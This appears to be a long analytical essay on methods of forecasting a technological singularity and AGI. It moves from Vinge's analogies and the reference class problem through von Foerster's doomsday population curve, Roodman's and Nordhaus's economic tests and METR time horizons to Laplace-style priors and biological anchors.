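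Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly. People can, so if he is right, the analogy doesn't show that we would fail to understand a superhuman intelligence. Vinge's argument requires that any mind fail to understand another that is far enough above it. The goldfish example doesn't favor this explanation over Hanson's, because goldfish both lack abstract thought and are far less intelligent than we are. A useful test would involve a large gap in ability and a weaker mind that can think abstractly. The grandmasters who seem to have learned from AlphaZero's moves come closest, though only within chess and only with concepts that had already proved teachable.

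The goldfish may also fail because it cannot hold enough in mind at once. This partly applies to people, who have limited memories and short lives. A person might follow every step of a superhuman design and never grasp the whole. But people can write things down and divide a problem among thousands of specialists, which greatly raises the limit on what they can understand.

The goldfish analogy therefore supports Vinge's strong claim less well than his mild one, that superhuman progress would be harder to understand than past advances. Knowing whether any mind that can reason abstractly could, with enough time, learn whatever another mind knows would settle the matter, but nobody knows this.

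### The reference class problem

An analogy usually relies on one past case, while a base rate relies on many. But choosing the cases for a base rate also requires judging which ones are similar enough to count. The philosopher Alan Hájek explained in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that people can classify one event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification.

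The neighbour of the family waiting for its kitchen had this problem when deciding whether to consider all the builder's recent jobs or only those in old houses. The builder may also have fitted some of those kitchens in winter, or with a new apprentice, and each description defines a class with its own rate. The only class that matches the new kitchen in every respect contains only that kitchen.

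Philosophers usually raise the reference class problem against definitions of probability as a frequency. Hájek argues that versions of it also affect rival definitions, including probability as a degree of belief. For example, a neighbour who has no statistics on kitchens still has to decide whether the age of the house should make her less confident.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, such as a bank that scores thousands of borrowers, but cannot solve it for an individual case. The transition is an individual case, and it could fit several classes. Someone could class it with past changes in growth mode and expect an enormous acceleration, with electricity and expect decades of slow adoption, or with Brin's list of disappointed transcendental hopes and expect very little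 to happen.

### The dispute over the outside view

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this choice in 2008 on a blog they both wrote for. Hanson complained that nearly everyone who wrote about the Singularity took the inside view, imagining in detail how it might happen. He thought people trust such stories too much because they forget how quickly errors build up in a long chain of reasoning. To take the outside view, he used past changes in growth mode as his reference class.

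Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works only when the new case comes from the same causal process as the old ones. A builder's next kitchen meets this condition because every job involves the same person, suppliers and over-optimistic habits. It is much less clear that one process produced animal brains, farms and factories, and a machine that improves its own design would add a cause that was missing from all of them.

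Yudkowsky's condition is close to Bartha's test, applied to many source cases instead of one. The best evidence for the outside view comes from repeated tasks like the builder's, so it gives little reason to trust three past speedups over a causal model. But the condition is easy to abuse, because anyone who dislikes a base rate can find some cause that the old cases lacked, as a builder can with each new kitchen. Hanson's worry about long chains of reasoning also remains, because a bad reference class does not make the inside view more accurate. Someone who claims a case is different should at least name the new cause and say what it changes, as Yudkowsky did with the feedback loop.

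Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, complained in 2021 that people used "outside view" to mean counting cases in a reference class, extending a trend, deferring to experts or distrusting whatever sounds strange. Evidence that counting cases works is not evidence that the other methods do. Kurzweil's curve, Hanson's growth modes and a survey of AI researchers could all be called outside views while giving different dates. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the phrase and naming the specific method instead.

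### Disputes about history

Fisher and Severini argue that people who dispute AI's future disagree mainly about how history and technology work, not just about method, and that technical knowledge of AI cannot settle this. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics." Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, regard the change as inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, regard it as likely under certain conditions. Weak skeptics, such as Modis, also forecast from long-run curves but choose different ones. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology over such long periods. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his analysis of AI's effects to the next ten years.

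Fisher and Severini say that everyone in the dispute has to take a position on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and people could recognise it, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. They treat the last as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, in which progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster and a Singularity follows if innovations do. They say that none of the answers can be proved scientifically.

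Modis's 2005 forecast of internet use shows how a general belief about growth can shape a prediction. He fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at around 72%, though he called the figure notional. About 92% of Americans now use the internet. An S-curve was a sensible choice, since a percentage of people cannot go above 100, but the early data did not show where this one would level off.

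Deferring to experts may not keep Singularity views out of a forecast. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who conducted the polls. Many may already have held Singularity views, in which case Bostrom was relying on those same views in a more respectable form.

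Fisher and Severini are right that nobody can prove the answers in advance, but evidence can still favour one answer. The estimates of r, the number that determines whether software progress can sustain itself, are attempts to measure Fisher and Severini's race between innovations and bottlenecks. They are rough, but new observations can change them.

The two also warn that belief in the transition may help to bring it about. If enough powerful competitors think that machines with human-level abilities are inevitable, each will rush to build them first. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) develops a similar idea, the "social singularity", which is a break in social life that people cause because they expect the technological one. Such expectations can be self-fulfilling, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. They can also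 be self-defeating, if people who expect machines to take over organise to stop them. The response counts as a social singularity only if it is strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest does not qualify.

If Jedlička is right, forecasts are an important cause that the usual precedents lack. Nobody in 1700 was preparing for the Industrial Revolution because someone had forecast it, so its course cannot show what people do with decades of warning.

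Jedlička's own precedents have a similar weakness. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 because the new looms threatened their living. AI may provoke resistance for the same reason, and he adds that the workers now at risk include skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. But the Luddites attacked machines that were already in use, so they are a reasonable precedent for resistance to AI that has taken people's jobs, but a poor one for a break that comes before the technology arrives. He calls his historical analogies "mainly heuristic" and does not claim that AI will repeat any of them.

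### Analogies as a source of things to check

Analogies have often served well as heuristics, or aids to discovery. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing drugs against spasms when he noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S. He had seen this effect only with morphine, so he guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain. Tests on animals, and eventually on people, showed that it did. The resemblance gave him a reason to test meperidine for pain relief, but it didn't prove that the drug would work. Franklin likewise ended his list of likenesses with the words "Let the experiment be made."

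Even a mistaken analogy can be useful. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms produce light much as tuning forks produce sound, so they searched the light for the patterns a vibrating fork would make. Quantum theory later gave an entirely different explanation, but the analogy had given physicists definite expectations, which helped them notice where the light didn't match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a misleading analogy can also become entrenched, so that researchers produce data to fit it. This is less likely if the analogy leads to a test it could fail.

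Vinge's comparison with animals suggests such a test. If faster simulation drives progress, AI should speed up research most in fields where a simulation can replace an experiment, such as mathematics. It should help least where researchers have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. If both kinds of research sped up equally, something other than simulation would have to be responsible.

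Researchers could also test the goldfish analogy by searching AlphaZero for concepts that other networks learn easily but strong human players never learn, however long they study the examples. Finding many such concepts would be much better evidence for Vinge's claim than the analogy is.

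## What a fitted curve can say about a break in the trend

A fitted curve is easier to test than an analogy because it gives a number for every year. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* that fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense, although the paper was about people rather than machines. The curve stayed close to the real population for more than thirty years and then failed completely.

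### The doomsday equation

Animals usually compete for food and space, so their populations grow more slowly as they get larger. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought humans might be different because they can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population could organise itself better against nature and grow faster. They let the percentage growth rate depend on the size of the population and used the data to estimate how strongly. Their estimate of b in the growth equation is about 1.01, almost the same as in Kremer's later model.

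The formula is:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, so it doubles each time the remaining years halve.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
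| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |

The 24 estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve, so the errors for 1960 and 1990 are typical in size. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the formula did better in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. Umpleby, who keeps a website about the paper, lists later *Science* articles titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987).

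The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. The formula implies that the rate rises every year, but it peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then fell. Before the peak, population had grown faster than the formula implied, which gave it a lead that took about two decades to disappear. Willms finds in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the real population was still ahead in 1994, while IBTimes UK has it falling behind from about 1993. The disagreement is trivial because the two lines cross at almost exactly that time. Anyone who watched only the total would have thought the law still held about a quarter of a century after the growth rate had stopped following it.

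The paper was partly a joke. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The subtitle also makes the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years. But TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* presented von Foerster as the latest person to predict the extinction of the human race, and called his equations "earnest and scholarly". He and his colleagues also had a serious purpose. They argued that technology had always kept up with population, so people would eventually be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, and they wanted societies to bring the birth rate down to about half its level at the time. It is now slightly less than half, according to IBTimes UK, and that fall is why population stopped following their curve.

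They were also more confident in the curve than the joke suggests. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population figures available to him, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If that were right, population would have followed one law for at least a thousand years, and a forecaster would have some reason to expect it to do so for another sixty years.

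Yakovenko, a physicist, fitted better population estimates, covering 10,000 BC to 2023, and found that a single curve does not describe them. Until about 1700, population follows a curve that reaches infinity in the year 3130. After that, it follows a much steeper curve that reaches infinity in 2030. A forecaster in 1700 who had today's estimates would have placed the singularity eleven centuries later than a forecaster in 1960 did. The older curve implies a population of about 0.8 billion today, a tenth of the real number. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels. The older curve fitted more than eleven thousand years of data but did not indicate that this change was coming.

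Population fell below the steeper curve after 2000. Yakovenko shows this by plotting one divided by the population. If growth is hyperbolic and b is 1, the plot is a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. His points lie close to a straight line from about 1800 to 2000, then bend away from zero.

Yakovenko describes the bend with a formula borrowed from quantum physics for a line that nears zero and turns back, which gives a population peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026). Yakovenko's own figure for 2023 was 8.06 billion, and the world has recently added about 70 million people a year, so the population has probably already passed his predicted peak. His curve fits three centuries of data very well, including the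 start of the slowdown, but data from the start of a slowdown are weak evidence of how far it will go.

Von Foerster and his colleagues gave their date a margin of five and a half years either way. Such a margin measures how tightly the data fix the date if the formula is right. It doesn't include the chance that the formula is wrong, or that a slightly different one would fit almost as well. In 2000 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. Yakovenko reports that they tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as dates for the singularity and found a suitable exponent for each, between 0.88 and 1.14. The modelling blog post *End of the world in 2026?* points out that even 2100 gives a reasonable fit with an exponent of 1.17.

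Johansen and Sornette took the singularity to mark a transition to "a qualitatively new behaviour", and did not expect an infinite population either. Their reading is close to what Vinge meant by "singularity". Population growth did begin to behave differently, but in the 1960s, long before any of these dates.

### World output and the random-growth model

Economists have found a similar acceleration in world economic output. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) tried to improve on a single smooth curve by adding chance to the growth equation. In his model, output grows on average at a rate that depends on its size, but random shocks also push it up or down at every moment. Plagues, wars and lucky runs of invention can therefore move output off the curve without refuting the model. It gives a range of possible futures, with a probability for each, instead of one date.

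Roodman estimated the model from figures that go back to 10,000 BC or earlier. In the technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he reports that if the future follows the fitted model, an explosion to infinite output is practically inevitable, with 2047 as the median year. Tom Davidson, whose later work on software explosions uses the number r, was then his colleague. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson notes that the model gives an even chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, compared with about 3% recently.

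The historical fit looks good, but most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of their predicted ranges, where only about a fifth would fall if the model had the right amount of randomness. The model therefore seems to predict much rougher growth than the record shows. One possible reason is that historians fill the gaps between early estimates with smooth lines. Early output figures also depend heavily on population, so the long acceleration in output is only partly independent of the acceleration in population that von Foerster found.

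Roodman's model fits worst in the period nearest to the forecast. He acknowledges that it has trouble with the stable growth of recent decades, when the world economy was larger than ever and, according to the model, growth should have been speeding up. Those decades are a tiny part of a series that covers twelve thousand years, so they have little effect on the fitted curve. But they are the best measured, and the causes of growth in those decades are the most likely to operate next year.

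Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains both the long acceleration and its end. Income per person in the richest countries has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. In the models he finds most plausible, new ideas get harder to find, so steady growth requires ever more people looking for them. For most of history, the loop between population and technology in Kremer's model supplied those people, and growth accelerated. Then families began to have fewer children as they became richer, a change called the demographic transition. Extra output no longer produced extra people, and growth stopped accelerating.

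On this account, von Foerster's curve and Roodman's curve failed because the same link in the loop broke. The 2047 date assumes that the loop is running, which it currently is not. Machines that could do people's work might mend it, since extra output would then buy extra workers again. The economy might then explode, but the date would depend on when such machines arrive, and no one could work that out from twelve thousand years of output figures.

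Roodman does not treat 2047 as a forecast. He finds that infinities disappear when the model includes natural resources that the economy can use up, and that an explosion can then lead to a collapse. In his article, published by Open Philanthropy, he concludes that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is "inherently unstable". He takes the wide range of futures more seriously than the median year. This is a reasonable use of the model, but a much weaker conclusion than the original curve seemed to support.

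### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) looks for signs that a break is coming before it shows up in growth itself. He starts from the fact that computing gets cheaper very quickly while most other things do not. How much this matters for the whole economy depends on how easily information can replace everything else.

A restaurant can buy better booking software every year, but the software cannot cook, so further improvements eventually have little effect on how many meals the restaurant serves. If machines could replace the cooks, waiters and drivers, the restaurant would buy more machines as they got cheaper, and the rapid progress of computing would spread to the rest of the business. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, the cheaper input gradually takes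 over production and growth accelerates without limit, while if it is below 1, growth settles at the pace of the slowly improving inputs.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth takes about seventy years to become enormous. Someone who extrapolated the growth rate of the first few decades would see no reason to expect an explosion. Nordhaus therefore worked out what other signs such an economy should show and checked each against American data.

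| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the American data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards industries where productivity grows fast | No such shift | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, drifting slightly downwards | Negative |
| Capital receives a growing share of income | Up by close to half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
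| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at a rising pace | 1.5% a year in the 1990s, 0.5% from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell slowly | Negative |
| Information capital makes up a growing share of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages rise faster and faster | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% from 2000 to 2013 | Negative |

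Nordhaus defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, which in his simulation happens when capital receives about 80% of income. At the pace since 2000, capital's share of income in the United States would reach that level around 2100. The share of information capital would take more than a century to reach 80%. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

The two positive results are weak. Some economists suspect that much of the rise in capital's share comes from housing or measurement errors, and the share of computers and similar equipment in the capital stock fell between 1990 and 2012. The dates are weaker still, because they come from extending a short trend in a straight line for most of a century, a kind of projection Nordhaus calls "primitive".

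The signs are more useful than the dates. They follow from a mechanism, so they could change while growth still looked normal, and anyone can keep checking them against new data, as Nordhaus hoped people would. The final version of his paper came out in 2021, but the data in the table end before large language models existed. The data are good evidence that older information technology was not taking over the economy, but they cannot show how easily a later kind of machine could replace people, because the elasticity of substitution depends on what machines can do.

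### Curves that level off

Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen commentators in the 1998 exchange on Vinge's essay, noticed a pattern in the quantities that people chose to extrapolate. They first plotted the world's population, and when its growth slowed, they plotted energy use. When that slowed too, they turned to expansion into space, and then to the speed and memory of computers. He concluded that people pay most attention to "the parameters that are just about to peak". He also recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

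This pattern arises because people plot things that have recently grown unusually fast, and unusual growth often doesn't last. For the same reason, the city that grew fastest last year will probably grow more slowly next year. This is a good reason to doubt any curve that became famous for its steepness, but it doesn't help predict when the curve will bend. Chislenko expected people to lose interest in computing power soon, but by Kurzweil's figures its price was still falling rapidly in 2024.

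Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, try to predict when AI will level off. They assume that AI develops in waves, each of them an S-curve, and fit the sum of three such curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems between 1950 and 2023. In their model, the current wave, based on deep learning, grows fastest in about 2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. They therefore think a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

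The S-curves score 0.9996 on the usual scale, where 1 means that a curve accounts for all the variation in the data, compared with 0.945 for a simple exponential. But the data are a cumulative total, which can never fall, so it is smooth and easy to fit. Another curve in the same comparison, a log-periodic power law, scores 0.9995. Johansen and Sornette use curves of this type for growth that oscillates as it approaches a singularity at a finite date. The two models therefore fit the past almost equally well, but they have opposite implications for the future. The S-curves have a smaller average percentage error, 3% against 15%, but that measure gives as much weight to the handful of systems from the 1950s as to the hundreds from recent years.

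The midpoint date of 2024 is also suspicious because the data end in 2023. When the team fitted S-curves to the number of AI papers in eight separate fields, every midpoint fell between 2018 and 2027. An S-curve is almost straight around its midpoint, so if recent growth has stopped accelerating even briefly, the fit tends to put the midpoint near the end of the data. Kelly complained that an exponential curve always seems to shoot upwards at its right-hand edge, and growth on an S-curve can just as easily seem to be starting to slow there.

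The model's first two waves level off at a combined total of about 79 systems, so someone who had fitted the same kind of curve before deep learning took off could have predicted that growth in AI was nearly over. The fitted total for 2023 is about 770, and roughly nine-tenths of it comes from the third wave. Jin and colleagues allow for a fourth wave and expect it to begin quietly, as the earlier ones did, but a fit to three waves can't be used to predict when a fourth might start or how large it would be.

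Finally, the curves show the number of systems and papers, not what the systems can do. If companies released half as many models next year but each was far more capable, the count would grow more slowly even though progress had sped up.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures ability more directly. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and estimates how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later.

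How fast the horizon is growing depends on where the measurement starts. UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later gave doubling times of about four months, although the institute used the stricter horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Projecting Opus 4.5's 320 minutes one year ahead, to November 2026, gives very different results:

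| Doubling time | Basis | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR's full series since 2019 | 19 hours |
| 131 days | METR's series since 2023 | 37 hours |
| About 4 months | Later readings | 43 hours |
| 89 days | METR's series since 2024 | 92 hours |

Nineteen hours is about two and a half working days, and 92 hours is more than two working weeks. These projections are each based on real data, and they differ this much after only one year.

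METR's doubling times get shorter as the starting date moves later, as they would under hyperbolic growth. A forecaster could fit a hyperbola and calculate a date for an infinite horizon, much as von Foerster did for population. But the periods overlap, the most recent one covers only two years, and later estimates of the doubling time are longer than 89 days. Even a system with an infinite horizon could have limited ability, because it would only need to complete half of all tasks, regardless of their length.

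In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% and delays the projections by no more than one or two months. A more serious problem is that METR considers measurements above about 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about 7 on the 196-day trend and about 10 on the 89-day trend. In the spring, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", which the 196-day trend does not reach until October. The slowest projection therefore looks too slow, but the current tasks cannot establish whether the true figure is now nearer 40 hours or 90.

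If the trend did steepen in 2024, the curve alone cannot show why. Companies spent more, researchers found new ways to train models, and AI began to help with AI research. Any of these could produce the same bend, but only the last would begin Good's feedback loop. Telling them apart requires evidence about the causes, such as Cunningham and colleagues' estimates of how much each gain in capability adds to research.

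A close fit is still useful for noticing a break, because it shows how large an error has to be before it is surprising. How soon people can notice the break depends on how fast the rival curves separate. With population, it took about thirty years for the change in the growth rate to become clear from the total. Rival trends for AI separate within months, so a break could show up in the data almost as it happens. But collecting that data requires people to design tasks and time one another doing them, which takes longer as the tasks get longer. The measurements are therefore likely to run out just as machines start to do work that takes people weeks.

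## How forecasters put a probability on something that has never happened

Fitting a curve can give a date for an event, but not the probability that it will happen. Von Foerster's margin of five and a half years left out the chance that his formula was wrong, which a government deciding whether to prepare for the transition also needs to know. Forecasters have no similar past cases to count, so they have had to estimate the probability in other ways.

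Most of these forecasters estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly machines that can do nearly all the mental work people can, will arrive. They define AGI differently, and the definition often changes the estimate more than the method does.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also works for a run of failures. Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and nobody knows what p is. Laplace treated all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. A run of n failures has probability (1 − p)^n, so each failure makes the high values of p less credible. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is the average of p, weighted by how well each value accounts for the failures:

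∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result is the same as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before starting to count.

In 2021, Davidson applied the rule to AGI in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. He counted each year as one attempt and started in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66, or about 1.5%. The chance of failing sixteen more times was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, which left a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

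By the start of 2026, six more years had passed without AGI, so the rule gives 1/72 for the next year and about 12% for the ten years to 2036. The estimate fell even though language models improved most during those years, because the rule depends only on whether AGI has arrived, not on progress towards it.

Davidson's main objection is to the rule's starting probability, which is 1/2 before any failures. Someone using the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving that year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. Anyone who knows how long ambitious research usually takes would have found that absurd. The high starting value also inflates later estimates, because 64 failures are not enough to cancel its effect.

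Dividing time differently also changes the early figures. If each month counts as an attempt, the chance of AGI within the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%. The forecast for 2036 stays at about 20%, because shorter attempts multiply past failures and remaining attempts by the same factor.

### Counting research and computing instead of years

Davidson kept the rule but replaced the 50% with a lower figure, which he calls the first-trial probability. If that probability is 1/N, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. To choose N, he considered how often similar efforts succeed, such as attempts by a serious scientific field to build an ambitious but feasible technology. He favoured values between 100 and 1,000, with 300 in the middle. With N at 300 and 64 years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1/364, and the chance of AGI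 by 2036 is about 4%.

He calls the result "semi-informative" because it includes a little knowledge about technology in general but none about the state of AI. The forecast depends heavily on that little knowledge. When N is 300, the chance of success reaches 50% after 299 years, so someone who held this view in 1956 would have given even odds of success by 2255. When N is 100, the year is 2055.

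Calendar years are also a crude measure of effort, since a field with ten thousand researchers gets more done in a year than a field with ten. Davidson tried counting every 1% increase in the total research done so far as one attempt. American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3% a year and the number of AI papers by about 11%, so a year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. The chance of AGI by 2036 only doubles, to 8%, because the faster growth also means more failed attempts in the past.

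In a third version, each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing used to develop one AI system counts as an attempt. This amount was growing very fast, so there would be many attempts before 2036.

| What counts as an attempt | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate | High estimate, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
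| 1% more computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column excludes failures before 2000, on the argument that nobody could afford enough computing to run a brain until about then. Davidson gave each of the three versions a starting weight of 30%, reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and adjusted the weights for the failures so far. He estimated the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. He says he set the weights by intuition.

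A reader of *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, an explanation of the method, called the method useless because there was never a clear "first trial" to assign a sensible probability to. The objection is fair if the method is taken literally, since nobody tries to build AGI once a year with a fixed chance of success. Davidson answers that his inputs matter much more than the assumption of yearly trials. He also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades these gave yearly chances within a factor of two of his own.

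Davidson's most useful result is that decades of failure can lower the yearly chance of AGI only slightly, although people often take seventy years without AGI as a reason to think it remote. When N is 300, the first 64 failures lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must therefore have expected, before the work began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years, or must have had evidence about how far researchers still had to go. Davidson deliberately left out that kind of evidence.

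### Biological anchors

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computing it would take to train a machine that can do what brains do, and when a developer could afford that much. Kurzweil had instead asked when a cheap computer would run as fast as a brain. Cotra based her estimates on several biological quantities, which she called anchors.

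One anchor is the computing that a brain does while a person grows up. Joseph Carlsmith, another colleague, estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a lifetime of learning comes to about 10^24 operations. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* describes the anchor at the other extreme, which is the computing done by all animals from the first ones with neurons to modern humans. Cotra estimated this at 10^41 operations. Most of her other anchors lie between these two and are estimates of the computing needed to train an artificial neural network comparable to a brain.

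Ajeya Cotra weighted each anchor and combined them with forecasts of computing prices, developers' budgets and algorithmic efficiency. Scott Alexander's blog post *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

How much the gap between 10^24 and 10^41 operations matters depends on how fast computing grows. Training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 operations. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the computing used for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold a year, developers would pass the lifetime anchor nine months after GPT-3 and reach the evolution anchor in about 2045. But most of that growth came from larger budgets. Cotra tentatively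 projected that computing would become a hundred times cheaper over sixteen years. At that pace, with a fixed budget, developers would need 140 years to reach the evolution anchor. Much therefore depends on how long spending can keep growing, which the biological anchors don't measure.

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. It begins with an imaginary conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book used a comparison with the brain to predict strong AI in about 2010. Yudkowsky's main objection is that brains and computer programs use resources so differently that the consumption of one is almost no guide to the needs of the other. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late,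 because he expected researchers to find better methods long before they had enough computing power to imitate evolution. In his view, people can often foresee that a technology will come eventually, but can almost never predict when until it is about two years away.

Holden Karnofsky replied that Cotra's report was meant to put bounds on the date, and that Yudkowsky had read it as an attempt to pinpoint one. The evolution anchor makes sense as an upper bound. If blind selection produced human intelligence with 10^41 operations, engineers with that much computing should have a good chance of doing the same. (Shulman and Bostrom's worry about Chalmers's argument, that evolution may usually fail, applies here too.) But an upper bound leaves open how much earlier the date will fall, and the forecast for that depends on the weights given to the anchors. Sarma and colleagues cite a critic, Jennifer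 Lin, who noted that the model's calculations may do little to change the views of people who start with different beliefs about the brain.

In 2026 Alexander reviewed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that Cotra had been right about most of the points people had challenged, including her claim that AI would improve as developers used more computing. But he thought a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible, and most of the discussion had moved to dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Sarma and colleagues attribute the change to computing and algorithms that improved faster than Cotra had assumed. Analysts who put newer trends into models of this type get central estimates of around 2030.

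This is a point in favour of the method, since people could find the assumption that had failed and replace it. It is also a reason to be cautious about the dates, which moved by about twenty years within six years. Alexander could only compare Cotra's forecast with other people's current forecasts, because AGI had not arrived.

### Multiplying the steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, reached a far lower probability. It set a demanding target, in which machines do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. It then divided progress toward that target into ten necessary steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

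| Step, by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| Machines learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not stop it | 70% | 0.7% |
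| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| No war stops it | 70% | 0.5% |
| No pandemic stops it | 90% | 0.4% |
| No severe depression stops it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 70% each give a combined probability of less than 3%. To reach 10%, the steps would have to average about 79%, and few people would assign such high probabilities to so many uncertain things.

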